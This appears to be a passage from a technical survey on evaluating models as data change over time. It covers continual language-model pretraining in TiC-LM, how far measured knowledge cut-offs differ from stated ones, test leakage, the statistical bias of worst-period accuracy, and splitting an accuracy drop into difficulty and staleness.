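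Training on each crawl produced a new checkpoint of the model. To save compute, Li and colleagues tested only 12 of these checkpoints: the first of each year from 2014 to 2024, and the last, from July 2024. They measured how well each checkpoint predicted unseen pages from earlier, current and later crawls.

To help avoid look-ahead leakage, they removed duplicate pages only within each month, left out a common quality filter because it had been trained on pages from all dates, and chose the training settings using only the first ten crawls.

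### Same-period, backward and forward scores

The score is loss, the logarithm of perplexity, so lower is better. A loss that is 0.05 higher means a perplexity about 5% higher. Let L(i,j) be the loss on month j of a model trained through month i. Some months are harder to predict than others, so Li and colleagues subtract the loss of a reference model, L*(j), on the same month:

regret(i,j) = L(i,j) − L*(j)

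The reference model is the same for every method. It trains from scratch on 220 billion tokens from all 114 crawls. Three averages then sum up the table:

- **Same-period score:** the mean regret where training ends in the test month (i = j).
- **Backward transfer:** the mean regret on months before training ended (j < i).
- **Forward transfer:** the mean regret on months after training ended (j > i).

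Comparing an old model with the same method's up-to-date model, L(j,j), would let a method improve its forward transfer by being bad at learning new data. The two invented methods below are tested on text from 2020, on which the reference model has a loss of 2.50.

| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of the 2018 model | 2.62 | 2.66 |
| Loss of the 2020 model | 2.52 | 2.64 |
| 2018 model minus the method's own 2020 model | 0.10 | 0.02 |
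| 2018 model minus the reference model | 0.12 | 0.16 |

B's 2018 model is worse than A's, but B seems to age five times more slowly when each method is measured against its own 2020 model. This is only because B's 2020 model is also bad, which makes the gap between B's two models small. With a common reference, A is ahead, because subtracting the same number from both methods can't change which is better in a given month.

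A method's own score is a safer baseline when every model is trained the same way. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, trained a separate small language model on each year of web text and subtracted L(j,j) from its losses. The extra loss grew with the gap between training and test years, and it was larger when models were tested on later years than on earlier ones. Some of this change came from the crawler rather than the web. In 2017, Common Crawl began to cover many more sites, and the number of different hosts in the three collections they studied doubled or tripled.

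Forward transfer in *TiC-LM* averages each checkpoint's scores on all later test dates. With 12 roughly yearly dates, that makes 66 scores, and the test date is on average a little over four years after the checkpoint. The 2014 checkpoint supplies 11 of the scores and the January 2024 checkpoint only one. The average therefore mostly measures how old versions of the model perform, and someone who updates every month would learn more from each checkpoint's score on the next test date.

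### Continual updating and retraining from scratch

Li and colleagues compared continual updating with retraining from scratch about every two years, seven times in all. Each retrained model was trained on as many tokens as the smaller updating run had used by the same date. Together, the seven models used 1,160 billion tokens.

Li and colleagues tried to limit forgetting with replay, which mixes old data into each update. They also tried lowering the learning rate from one update to the next, so that each training step would change the weights less in later updates. The table gives regret on general web text.

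| Training method | Total tokens, billions | Backward | Same period | Forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New pages only | 440 | 0.082 | −0.011 | 0.145 |
| Half new, half old | 440 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.151 |
| Half new, half old, falling learning rate | 440 | −0.002 | 0.016 | 0.154 |
| Equal share from every month so far | 440 | 0.001 | 0.044 | 0.164 |
| Half new, half old, falling learning rate | 220 | 0.025 | 0.055 | 0.171 |
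| Retraining every two years | 1,160 | −0.003 | 0.037 | 0.163 |

The 440-billion-token run with half old pages in its training data and a falling learning rate used 62% less training compute than periodic retraining. It did almost as well on old pages and better on current and future ones. Part of its lead on current pages comes from more frequent updates, since the latest retrained model was already about a year old at half of the 12 test dates.

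The two methods use different amounts of compute, though, both in total and per model. By July 2024, the updated model had trained on 440 billion tokens and the newest retrained model on only 220 billion. When the updated model also trained on only 220 billion tokens, it did worse than periodic retraining on all three scores, although it used less than a fifth as much compute in total.

The saving in computation also depends on the developer needing a usable model throughout the 11 years. A developer who wanted only a July 2024 model could train it from scratch on 220 billion tokens, half as many as the larger updating run used. On a set of 22 undated tests of knowledge and language understanding, that model scored 50.6, and the best updated model scored 50.1.

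Undated tests are a poor measure of how outdated a model is. The model trained only on the May 2013 crawl scored 48.5 on them, two points below a model trained on 11 more years of data.

Short tests can also miss forgetting. In the smaller run trained only on new pages, backward regret was 0.002 over the first ten crawls, which were used for tuning, and 0.072 over the whole period. A developer who looked only at those ten crawls would have seen little reason to keep old data.

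### How much old data to keep for different subjects

On general web text, equal shares from every month worked badly because there were so many months that, by the last update, less than 1% of the tokens came from the newest crawl. Equal shares had been the recommended approach in an earlier benchmark for image models, which had about a tenth as many updates. In the smaller run, raising the share of new pages from 10% to 50% lowered same-period regret from 0.066 to 0.042 and raised backward regret by only 0.002.

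The best mix varied by subject. Li and colleagues tested the models on accepted answers from Stack Overflow, a site for programming questions, and from its sister site for mathematics. They also used the manuals of two programming libraries, NumPy (which dates back to 1995) and PyTorch (released in 2016). The table gives same-period regret for the larger run without the falling learning rate.

| Subject | New pages only | Half old | Equal share per month | Retraining every two years |
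|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow | 0.045 | 0.065 | 0.087 | 0.056 |
| PyTorch manual | −0.002 | 0.032 | 0.119 | 0.057 |
| Mathematics answers | 0.030 | −0.008 | −0.025 | −0.028 |
| NumPy manual | 0.070 | 0.038 | 0.038 | 0.008 |
| Mean of the four | 0.036 | 0.032 | 0.055 | 0.023 |

Using half old pages instead of none hardly changed the mean, but old pages improved results on mathematics and NumPy by more than 0.03 and worsened results on PyTorch by about as much. Many of the old pages were from before PyTorch existed. The crawls from before February 2016 were the most useful for mathematics, so a model trained only on new pages gradually got worse at mathematics and could not easily recover.

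The mean also doesn't show how the comparison between updating and retraining varies by subject. On NumPy, no updating method came within 0.02 of the periodically retrained models, while on PyTorch and Stack Overflow, even training on new pages alone beat the retrained models. Li and colleagues suggest using about half old pages as a compromise that avoids very bad results on any subject. A developer who cares about one subject could do better by testing several shares of old pages on recent text about that subject.

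Thomas and colleagues found a similar split when they compared training on all past web text with training on only the last five years. Models trained on the last five years usually predicted the next year's web pages and medical abstracts better, but had no clear advantage on scientific papers from arXiv. Choosing between the two options by the most recent year's test results was right in 97% of cases. For general web text, choosing by five-year-old results was right only 51% of the time, about chance.

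For Wikipedia passages that changed in a given month, however, the models in *TiC-LM* often made their best predictions several years after training on that month's crawl, even without replay. Pages about an event keep appearing long after it happens, so the date of a crawl is only a rough guide to what a model has learned from it.

This delay may explain a result from Fabre, Pilchen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Data Temporality Impact on Large Language Models Pre-training*. They trained one model with 6 billion weights on crawls from 2018 to 2025 in date order, and another on shuffled pages from 2020 to 2024, using 2.5 trillion tokens for each. The two had about equal general language ability, but the model trained in date order was more accurate on recent facts. The shuffled model did best on older years, possibly because older facts appeared more often in its data. The comparison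 is imperfect because only the ordered model's data included pages from 2025, which also describe events of 2024.

### Uncertain training cut-offs

A train-once test requires knowing when training ended. For most language models, outsiders have only the cut-off date that the developer states. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) says that developers state this date to warn users about outdated answers, and that a model may contain information about events up to a few months later. The release date is a safer boundary because most developers don't change a model's weights after release. Even with this boundary, hidden instructions that the developer adds to each conversation can contain newer facts.

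Several researchers have tried to measure a model's cut-off. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) uses a method from Cheng and colleagues that tests the model on dated versions of the same documents and finds the month whose version it predicts best. The method needs the model's word probabilities, which many companies keep private.

Other methods need only a model's answers to questions about facts with known dates. For *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,713 questions about news from 2021 to 2025 and looked for dates at which a model's answers suddenly got worse. For *FinCutBench*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) used 9,000 multiple-choice questions about financial facts, 200 for each month from January 2023 to September 2026, and looked for the first month in which accuracy had fallen to the low level of later months.

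| Model | Stated cut-off | Measured date | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2023 | LLMLagBench |
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | November 2024 and January 2025 | LLMLagBench |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | February 2023 and December 2024 | LLMLagBench |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 | February 2025 | FinCutBench |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | February 2026 | June 2026 | FinCutBench |
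| GPT-6 Astra | April 2026 | June 2026 | FinCutBench |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | June 2026 | June 2026 | FinCutBench |

Stated cut-off dates can be too early or too late. A tester who relied on the stated date for GPT-5.6 Sol would treat questions from the spring of 2026 as unseen, although its training data may include some of the answers. GPT-OSS-120B seems to lack many facts from the last months before its stated cut-off, so a test on the period its training data supposedly covers would include questions it can't answer.

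A single date may also be the wrong way to describe a model's knowledge cutoff. Claude Haiku 5.5's accuracy began to fall in October 2025 and reached its low level eight months later. Anthropic gives two dates for Claude Haiku 4.5, February 2025 for reliable knowledge and July 2025 for the end of the training data. The measured date for Claude Haiku 4.5 is also uncertain. When Li, Wan and colleagues resampled the questions, most results fell between July 2024 and April 2025.

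Refusals also make accuracy harder to measure. Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer 29% of the questions about events before February 2023, 47% of those up to December 2024 and 95% of later ones. A developer can train a model to decline questions about recent events even when its training data covers them, so a sudden fall in correct answers can reflect refusals as well as missing knowledge.

### Leaked questions and outdated knowledge

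Suppose a model correctly answers 80% of questions from before its training cut-off and 65% of later ones. If the later questions are about newer events, the model's knowledge is out of date, and training it on newer data should help. But if the older questions were in its training data, it may have memorized the answers. In that case the 80% is inflated, and 65% is the better estimate of its ability.

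In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) tried to tell these apart by asking two kinds of question about the same scientific papers. For the first kind, they had a language model write 1,643 multi-step problems in mathematics and physics. The papers covered 26 months around the cut-offs of eight models. Accuracy rose by 2.2 points on average after the cut-off, perhaps because the newer papers gave easier problems.

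For the second kind, they blanked out words in the papers' abstracts. After the cut-off, three models' accuracy in filling the blanks fell by 3.5 to 5.3 points on one set of papers, and three other models' accuracy fell by 0.7 to 2.3 points on another set. If the models' mathematical ability had become outdated, their accuracy on the problems should have fallen too, so memory of the abstracts better explains the drop.

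Rewording had a similar effect on LiveCodeBench, a set of dated programming problems. GPT-4 and GPT-4o did clearly worse on problems published after their cut-offs, but when Zhang and colleagues had another model rewrite 400 problems without changing the solutions, there was no longer a clear drop. Results were mixed on questions about news events. GPT-4o-mini's score fell by 7.6 points after its cut-off on the original questions and by 5.0 points on the reworded ones. A remaining drop is to be expected if the model didn't know about the newer events.

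If accuracy doesn't drop, test material may still have leaked into the training data. Zhang and colleagues took 40 papers known to be in an open model's training data and estimated which of 10,000 training documents had most influenced its answers. The source paper was always in the top three for fill-in questions, but only 25% of the time for the rewritten problems. Rewording can therefore hide a leak from this kind of test, so testers still need to check the training data where possible.

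### Accuracy on questions dated after the cut-off

Later questions may also just be harder. A second model with a different cut-off can help check this, much as the reference model does in *TiC-LM*.

In *Are LLMs Prescient?*, Dai, Teehan and Ren (2024) had language models write 31,510 questions from daily news between 2020 and 2024. The task changes at a model's training cut-off, because the model could have read the answers to questions about earlier events but had to predict later ones. These are yearly accuracies on the multiple-choice questions, where random guessing would score 25%.

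| Model and stated cut-off | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, April 2023 | 70.6 | 70.6 | 66.8 | 56.4 | 51.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, April 2024 | 76.9 | 77.7 | 74.3 | 69.4 | 61.8 |

From 2021 to 2023, GPT-4's score fell 14.3 points and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell 8.3, although all of those years were before Claude's cut-off. If Claude's drop came from harder questions, only about six points of GPT-4's drop would be due to its earlier cut-off. Six points may be an underestimate, because Claude's training data probably also covered 2023 less fully than 2021.

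The true-or-false results need more caution because Dai and colleagues counted refusals as errors. The accuracy of Mixtral-8x7B, which refused often, fell from 57.8% in 2020 to 36.0% in 2024, below the roughly 50% expected from guessing. *TiEBe* (2025), a test of knowledge about world events, also found stable accuracy for 2015 to 2022 and then a drop for 2023 to 2025, when most models refused more often.

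An older model can serve as a control too. Li, Wan and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Sol to recall companies' reported earnings per share. Its answers were correct within a small margin for 87.3% of results published before its knowledge began to decline, and for 31.3% of those published after its measured knowledge boundary. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-72B, an older model, fell only 9.3 percentage points on the same questions, so most of Sol's drop came from missing knowledge.

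They then gave both models only information from before each quarter began and asked for a forecast. Sol's average error, relative to the share price, more than doubled from the first group to the second. The older model's error grew by slightly more, and simple rules based on past earnings also did worse, so the later quarters were harder to forecast. The test gives no clear evidence that Sol's cut-off made its forecasts worse.

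Even with a control, a test with few new questions may not show why accuracy drops. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026) has 23,777 puzzles written by people, but its date comparison had only 56 from after most of the models' cut-offs, so each model's accuracy on those 56 has a standard error of about seven percentage points. Three newer models, whose stated cut-offs were late enough to include these puzzles, also did worse on them. Harder puzzles may therefore explain part of the drop in the other models, but the sample is too small to say how much.

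Accuracy doesn't always fall for later dates. Thomas and colleagues found that two GPT-5.6 models did worse in later years at predicting which papers a scientific article cites, but better at answering questions about news from 2007 to 2020. Across 19 open models and 12 dated datasets, the latest year's score predicted the next year's with about a third less error than the average of all past years did. An average over many years can therefore mislead a developer even when every test question is sound.

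### New facts from search tools

Unlike the malware detectors and hospital models, a language model can use facts from after its training cut-off without any change to its weights, if a search tool finds relevant articles and adds their text to the question. The owner can then update the collection of articles daily and the model yearly, so evaluators have to report both the model's cut-off date and the date of the newest article.

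Dai and colleagues gave models five articles per question, all published before the day of the event. Without that limit, a search could return the answer, which would be look-ahead leakage. Newer articles clearly helped Mixtral-8x7B, but Llama-3-8B sometimes did worse with articles than with none when the newest article was from before the model's own cut-off.

Accuracy still declined over the years when the models used search. For most models, it declined even when Dai and colleagues supplied the article that contained the answer, though accuracy then approached 90%. They conclude that the models had an outdated grasp of language and the world, which search can't fix. That is possible, but the later articles or questions may also have been harder to understand. Testing a newer model on the same questions and articles would help to separate the two explanations.

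## Average accuracy against worst-period accuracy across the cases

The seven cases summed up their test periods with different scores, and every score left something out.

| Case | Main score | What the score left out |
|---|---|---|
| Wild-Time | Average and worst-period accuracy | How long accuracy stayed low |
| Forecasting methods | Average and worst-period accuracy for TEA, average only for LoTiC | Whether LoTiC's gains extend to the worst period |
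| Malware | AUT, in effect an average of monthly scores | Drebin's score of 0.14 in the last three months, behind a four-year figure of 0.50 |
| Medical records | Average AUROC at each staleness | Sudden falls in a single year, such as 2004 for lung cancer |
| Business tables | One score for the whole test period | Much larger errors at certain times of day for cooking times |
| Data streams | Running accuracy | Stretches in which a classifier did worse than repeating the last label |
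| Language models | Mean regret over many pairs of dates | How well a recent checkpoint predicts the next few months, because early checkpoints supply most of the scores |

Only Yao and colleagues' study of Wild-Time and Liu and colleagues' study of forecasting methods regularly reported worst-period accuracy. Using it instead of average accuracy changed which method scored best on five of six tasks in the Wild-Time study, though never clearly, and in one of 14 comparisons in the forecasting study.

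The choice between average and worst-period accuracy matters more when an owner has to decide whether a model is good enough. On Yearbook, standard training has an average accuracy of 79.5% and a worst-year accuracy of 63.1%, so it would meet a 75% requirement only if the requirement applied to the average.

A model can have a low worst-period score even when it is up to date. When Yao and colleagues trained on portraits from all years, the worst year's accuracy was still only 78.6%, 16 points below the average. At least one year's portraits seem to be hard even for an up-to-date model.

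*WILDS* has a similar example, in which a model has to find heads of wheat in photographs of fields. The lowest accuracy for any photo session was 16.0%, but a model trained on other photographs from that session scored only 34.7% on it. Because some sessions are harder than others, *WILDS* reports the average over sessions instead of the worst one. Another way to account for differences in difficulty is to subtract a reference model's score on the same period, as *TiC-LM* does.

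### Why the lowest of several scores is too low

Even if a model is equally accurate in every period, its worst-period score will usually be below its true accuracy. Suppose the true accuracy is 80% in each of ten periods, and the tester scores 100 examples from each. The standard error of one score is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04, or 4 points. Each score is correct on average, but the tester reports whichever one came out lowest. There is an 82% chance that at least one of the ten is more than 4 points too low. If the errors follow a normal distribution, then

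expected minimum = true accuracy − c × standard error

where c is 0.85 for three periods, 1.16 for five, 1.54 for ten and 2.19 for 43. The table applies this to a model that is always 80% accurate.

| Periods | Test examples per period | Standard error | Expected minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 4.0 | 76.6 |
| 10 | 100 | 4.0 | 73.8 |
| 5 | 200 | 2.8 | 76.7 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 0.4 | 79.4 |
| 43 | 500 | 1.8 | 76.1 |

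The same 1,000 examples can be divided into ten periods of 100 or five periods of 200, each twice as long. Using the longer periods alone raises the expected worst-period accuracy by almost three points. Worst-period scores are therefore not comparable between tests that differ in the number of periods, their length or the number of examples per period.

The test size in the last row is about that of Yearbook, so chance could explain about four points of the 16-point gap between average and worst-year accuracy under standard training. On arXiv, where each of the six test years has about 100,000 titles or more, chance explains only about 0.2 points of the 1.85-point gap.

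Mussard, Gauffre and colleagues (2025), in *Stylized Meta-Album*, make the same argument about groups of images. They set c to √(2 ln m) for m groups, an approximation for large m. For ten groups it gives 2.15 instead of 1.54, which would lower the expected minimum from 73.8 to 71.4.

The bias is smaller when one period is much worse than the others, because that period then nearly always has the lowest score. Ranking two models by their lowest scores can therefore put them in the wrong order, even on the same test. Suppose one model is 80% accurate in all ten periods, and another is 85% accurate in nine and 75% in the tenth. The steady model is five points better in its worst period. But with 100 examples per period, its lowest score will average about 73.8%, compared with about 74.5% for the uneven model.

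### Making worst-period scores comparable

The simplest remedy is to test on the same number of examples from every period and compare only tests with the same number of periods. This removes an unfair difference between tests, but the minimum measured accuracy is still too low.

Larger test sets reduce the bias itself. One *WILDS* task is to detect toxic online comments, with accuracy measured separately for comments that mention different groups of people. To measure the worst result more accurately, *WILDS* tripled the original test set and merged some of the smaller categories, so that each scored category had at least 500 toxic and 500 non-toxic comments. But merging can hide a bad result for a small category within a larger one.

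A model's owner who needs at least 75% accuracy in every period can calculate a lower 95% confidence bound on accuracy for each period and require all of the bounds to be above 75%. With 100 examples per period, the model has to score about 82% in every period to pass. Models that fall short of 75% will rarely pass a test this small, but many that meet the requirement will fail it too.

A tester who wants to show that accuracy has fallen must also allow for the number of periods tested. A model with a true accuracy of 80% has about a 5% chance of scoring 73% or less on 100 examples in any given period, but a more than 40% chance of doing so in at least one of ten periods.

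Bootstrap resampling can overstate how much a model's accuracy varies between groups. In this method, the tester repeatedly draws new test sets from the existing one to see how much the score varies. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, simulated 100 groups of 50 people for whom a model was equally accurate. Even after they subtracted the sampling error in the original scores, none of the 95% bootstrap intervals included the true variance of zero, because resampling adds a second layer of error. When they corrected for both layers, 99.7% of the intervals included the true value.

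That correction is for the variance, but the minimum has the same problem. In the example with ten periods, the lowest resampled score would average about 71.3, or 2.5 points below the lowest original score. A tester who took 2.5 points as the bias and added them to the lowest original score would get about 76, still well below the true 80.

A separate sample removes this bias. The tester splits each period's test data in half, uses the first half to find the worst period, and scores that period on the second half. In the example, the second score averages 80%, because the bad luck in the first half doesn't carry over. However, a score based on 50 examples has a standard error of 5.7 points. The tester may also pick the wrong period from the first half, and then the second score will overstate accuracy in the true worst period.

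### Weighting by period or by example

An average over m periods is w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + wₘRₘ, where Rᵢ is the accuracy in period i and wᵢ is that period's weight. Weighting by period sets every weight to 1/m, while weighting by example sets each weight to the period's share of all test examples.

On the later satellite images in the *WILDS* test, standard training scored 53.0% overall and 48.1% in 2017, the worse of the two years. Yao and colleagues count 15,959 of these images from 2016 and 6,149 from 2017, so accuracy in 2016 must have been about 54.9%. If the two years are weighted equally, the average is 51.5%.

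A hypothetical competing model that scored 53% in 2016 and 51% in 2017 would have the higher average if each year counted equally (52.0% to 51.5%), but the lower average if each image counted equally (52.4% to 53.0%).

The published results contain a small reversal of this kind when the regions are weighted differently. Over all the later images, IRM scores 50.8% and CORAL scores 50.5%, but if each of the five regions counts equally, CORAL leads by 49.2% to 49.1%. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance.

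The right weights depend on why some periods have more examples. If more people used the model in those periods, weighting by example correctly gives errors from those periods more influence. If someone simply collected or labeled more data, weighting periods equally is more sensible, and weighting them by expected use is better still. The wheat sessions in *WILDS* count equally because they range from 17 to 200 images in the test set. *Chaos Is a LADDER* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports both overall and group-averaged accuracy, so readers can check whether the choice matters.

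### The worst region within a period

A model can have acceptable accuracy over a period and still fail for a group within it. These are the regional accuracies on the *WILDS* satellite images for a model trained with the standard method on images from 2002 to 2013.

| Region | Test images from the training years | Test images from 2016 and 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 69.1 | 32.3 |
| Americas | 61.4 | 55.7 |
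| Asia | 58.9 | 55.4 |
| Europe | 58.4 | 55.6 |
| Oceania | 69.9 | 59.1 |
| All images | 59.7 | 53.0 |

The worst-year score is 48.1%, which gives no hint that accuracy in Africa was 32.3%.

A worst-region score can also understate a decline, because the worst region may change. *WILDS* reports that worst-region accuracy fell by 26.0 points, but this figure compares Europe, usually the worst region in the training years, with Africa in the later years. Accuracy in Africa fell by 36.8 points.

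Newer training data helped the worst region most. When half the training images came from 2013 or later, with the total unchanged, average accuracy on the later images rose by 4.4 points and worst-region accuracy by 16.3 points, to 48.6%. A shortage of African images can't fully explain the low accuracy in Africa, since Oceania had even fewer training images and the highest accuracy. *WILDS* suggests that part of the reason is Africa's different mix of land uses, with many more single homes and fewer recreational facilities.

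*Accuracy on the Line* (2021) points out that worst-region accuracy on later images reflects both change over time and differences between regions. The best method by this measure can also differ from the best by average accuracy. In *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization* (2021), a method called Fish had the highest worst-region accuracy on these images but came second to standard training in average accuracy.

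Checking accuracy by region before installing the model would not have revealed the problem, because Africa then had the second-highest accuracy. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (2024) offers an early warning by estimating accuracy on the worst subpopulation in data from the training years. This can reveal existing weaknesses, but accuracy for a group may fall only later.

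Scoring every region in every year would find more failures but make the lowest score less reliable. Sixteen years and five regions give 80 scores, many based on few images. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) notes that the expected squared error of a group's score is typically inversely proportional to the group's size. In its diabetes data, almost half the groups had fewer than 25 people.

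### Measures between the average and the minimum

Two models can have the same average and the same minimum but very different records. Here are invented monthly accuracies for two models, sorted from highest to lowest:

- Model G: 86, 85, 84, 84, 83, 82, 81, 80, 74, 61
- Model H: 90, 90, 90, 88, 88, 86, 72, 70, 65, 61

| Measure | G | H |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 80 | 80 |
| Minimum | 61 | 61 |
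| Second-lowest month | 74 | 65 |
| Mean of the three lowest months | 71.7 | 65.3 |
| Months below 75% | 2 | 4 |

The second-lowest month is a low quantile, a level that accuracy falls below in only a small share of periods. It doesn't depend on how bad the worst month was. The mean of the lowest three months includes the worst month but depends on it less than the minimum does. The number of months below a required accuracy is the easiest to relate to a contract or a safety rule, but it treats a month at 74% the same as a month at 40%.

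Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, use quantiles to train models as well as to test them. They measure risk, the average loss in a domain, so lower is better. For a chosen probability α, they look for the model with the smallest t such that

Pr(risk in a new domain ≤ t) ≥ α

Setting α = 1 gives the worst case, and α = 0.5 gives the median. Tests of the method used photographs from wildlife cameras, where each camera is a domain. The models had to identify animals in pictures from 48 new cameras.

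| Training method | Mean risk | Risk at the 90% quantile | Risk on the worst camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 1.31 | 2.73 | 5.25 |
| Quantile training, α = 0.75 | 1.05 | 2.35 | 5.45 |
| Quantile training, α = 0.90 | 0.98 | 1.81 | 4.48 |
| Quantile training, α = 0.99 | 0.99 | 2.00 | 3.55 |

The model with α = 0.75 beats standard training on average and at the 90% quantile, but does slightly worse on the worst of the 48 cameras. A tester who looked only at the worst camera would reject it.

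Quantiles need many domains, and Eastwood and colleagues didn't compare them on datasets with only four or six domains. Most Wild-Time tasks have two to six test periods. Yearbook, with 43 test years, and the malware test, with 48 months, have enough for quantiles.

The method also assumes that new domains come from the same distribution as the old ones. That may be reasonable for cameras, but time periods come in order, and the data can drift in one direction. So even if accuracy stayed above some level in 90% of past months, it may stay above that level in fewer than 90% of future months.

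With fewer periods, the mean of the few worst scores is a practical compromise. Mussard and colleagues used it to choose training settings for image classifiers. With 64 groups, choosing by the mean of the three worst validation groups gave higher worst-group test accuracy on five of six datasets than choosing by the single worst group. With 16 groups, it did so on only three. Averaging several scores seems to help most when there are many groups and the lowest score is likely to be low by chance.

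### When to use the average and when to use the minimum

Average accuracy is useful because it predicts the total number of errors. If a model's average accuracy is 92%, with each period weighted by its share of the predictions, the owner can expect about 800 errors in 10,000 predictions. The average is the right basis for a decision when all errors are about equally harmful. It is also more precise than worst-period accuracy. In the example with ten periods of 100 examples, the average has a standard error of 1.3 percentage points, while worst-period accuracy has a standard deviation of about 2.3.

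The case for using worst-period accuracy is that good periods can't make up for some failures. If a malware detector misses most new threats for three months, its good results in earlier years don't help the people whose phones were infected.

Protecting the worst group can mean more errors overall. On the toxic-comment task in *WILDS*, standard training had an average accuracy of 92.2% and a worst-group accuracy of 56.0%. Giving toxic and non-toxic comments equal weight in training raised worst-group accuracy to 69.2% but lowered average accuracy to 89.8%, which is about 240 more errors per 10,000 comments. Neither score is enough to decide whether that is worthwhile. None of the seven cases has such a clear trade-off between average and worst-period accuracy, so an owner can often choose a method by its average and then check whether its worst periods are acceptable.

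Accuracy can fall below the lowest score measured so far. If good and bad periods came in random order, after ten tested periods the next one would have a 1 in 11 chance of being the worst yet, and the next ten would have an even chance of including a new low. If the data keep moving away from what the model learned, a new low is more likely. A model owner who needs accuracy to stay above some level has to keep collecting labels and measuring accuracy while the model is in use.

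## Training once against periodic updating across the cases

The seven cases differ in what the developers updated, how often they did it and how far ahead they tested.

| Case | What an update involved | Interval | Test distance | Work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wild-Time | Training one model further on the newest period | One year (three for hospital records) | 3 to 10 years | 100 to 1,000 training steps per update |
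| Forecasting methods | Fine-tuning the last model on the newest period | One year or one month | 3 to 10 years, or 12 months | One short training run per period |
| Malware | Retraining on old apps plus some or all of the new ones | One month | One month | 1,993 to 201,490 labels over four years |
| Medical records | Training a new model on all past data or a recent window | One year or one month | Every later period, up to 35 years | 36 models per method for cancer |
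| Business tables | No update | – | One test period | One model per split |
| Data streams | Learning from each new label | One example | The next example, or one up to 16,384 later | One label per example |
| Language models | Training one model further on new web pages, with or without old ones | One month | Up to ten years | 220 or 440 billion tokens in total |

A train-once test measures how well one model stays accurate over time, while a test with updates measures a whole maintenance procedure. That procedure includes the schedule, the supply of labels, the choice of training data and the weights from which each update starts, and changing any of these can affect the score. In a test on monthly news, Madaan and colleagues got better predictions of future text when each month's model started from the previous month's weights than when every month's model started from the same pretrained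 model.

Two methods can rank differently when trained once than when updated regularly. In the malware test by Kan and colleagues, DeepDrebin scored slightly below Drebin without updates but above it with full monthly retraining. The difference without updates is too small to matter, but an owner who plans to retrain has a reason to choose DeepDrebin that the train-once test does not show.

### Splitting a drop into difficulty and staleness

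Accuracy can fall between period i and a later period j because the later data are harder or because the model is out of date. A fresh model, trained on period j and tested on held-out examples from the same period, lets us separate the two:

R(i,i) − R(i,j) = [R(i,i) − R(j,j)] + [R(j,j) − R(i,j)]

The first bracket is the part due to difficulty, and the second is due to staleness. Suppose a model scores 90% on held-out data from its training period and 78% on a later period, where a fresh model scores 84%. The 12-point drop consists of 90 − 84 = 6 points of difficulty and 84 − 78 = 6 points of staleness. Newer training data could recover only the 6 points of staleness.

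A model can also be stale even if its accuracy doesn't drop. If the old model scores 90% in both periods and a newly trained one scores 95% on the later period, the later data are 5 points easier, which offsets the 5 points the old model lost to staleness.

Without updates, the AUROC of the admission model at the children's hospital in Perth fell by 0.053 from 2019 to 2024. The version retrained every week ended 0.039 higher than the one without updates, so 0.039 of the drop came from staleness and the other 0.014 from difficulty. Retraining could therefore prevent about three quarters of the loss. This split is approximate because 2019 was already a test year.

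The calculation assumes that the two models differ only in the dates of their training data, and have the same training method, number of training examples, amount of computation and care in tuning. Suppose the fresh model in the first example had twice as much data, and the extra data raised its accuracy by 2 points. With equal data it would have scored 82%, so the correct split would be 8 points of difficulty and 4 of staleness. In Madaan and colleagues' news summaries, a model trained once, in January 2012, had about 30% higher perplexity on later months than a model updated monthly. Difficulty cannot explain the gap, because both models were tested on the same months, but the updated model had also trained on more articles, which may explain part of it.

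Both models should also be tested on the same later examples, with no near-copies of them in the fresh model's training data. Near-copies would raise the fresh model's score and make the old one look more stale than it is.

"Difficulty" here means difficulty for one training method with the inputs available. When American cancer registries dropped their ten-digit code, even newly trained models had to work without it. Any accuracy they lost as a result would count as difficulty, although the patients themselves were no harder to assess.

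The fresh model is a diagnostic tool, because nobody can train on a period's labels before the period begins. If a model trained on data through the previous period scores 82% in the example, retraining every period would recover 4 of the 6 points lost to staleness. The other 2 would still be lost because the model is always one period behind.

An owner can approximate the fresh model with little compute while the installed one is still in use. Katz (2026), in *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, recommends training a small "shadow" model on recent data. If it clearly beats the installed model, the installed model is out of date. If both do badly, the cause may be faulty inputs or labels. But the shadow model may also do badly because it is small, and the comparison would then understate how out of date the installed model is. Comparing the shadow model with an equally small model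 trained on the old data would avoid this.

### Choosing the horizon

The test horizon K should be D + U, where U is the number of periods between updates and D is the number of periods labels take to arrive. When a new model goes into use, its newest training data are already D periods old. By the time the next model replaces it, it is predicting D + U periods past those data. Only the last U scores in each window therefore describe the model in use. Time spent checking and approving a new model adds to D.

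A delay in receiving labels can reverse which method scores higher. With yearly updates and immediate labels, the hypothetical methods A and B from the opening section average 89% and 79.7%. If labels take a year to arrive, the relevant scores are those for two years ahead, which are 84% and 70% for A and 78% and 77% for B. A's average falls to 77% and B's to 77.5%, which puts B ahead by half a point.

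Yao and colleagues updated their Yearbook models every year but tested each one on the next ten years to see how well it lasted. Their results therefore cover both freshly updated models and outdated ones. For an owner who updates yearly and has labels immediately, only the first of the ten scores matters. The other nine show what would happen if the updates stopped.

*Demand Forecasting for Platelet Usage* (2021) matched deployment more closely by setting both the test window and the step between cut-offs equal to the retraining period. Each day of the test year then counts once, with the prediction of the model that would have been in use that day. Overlapping windows would count some days more than once.

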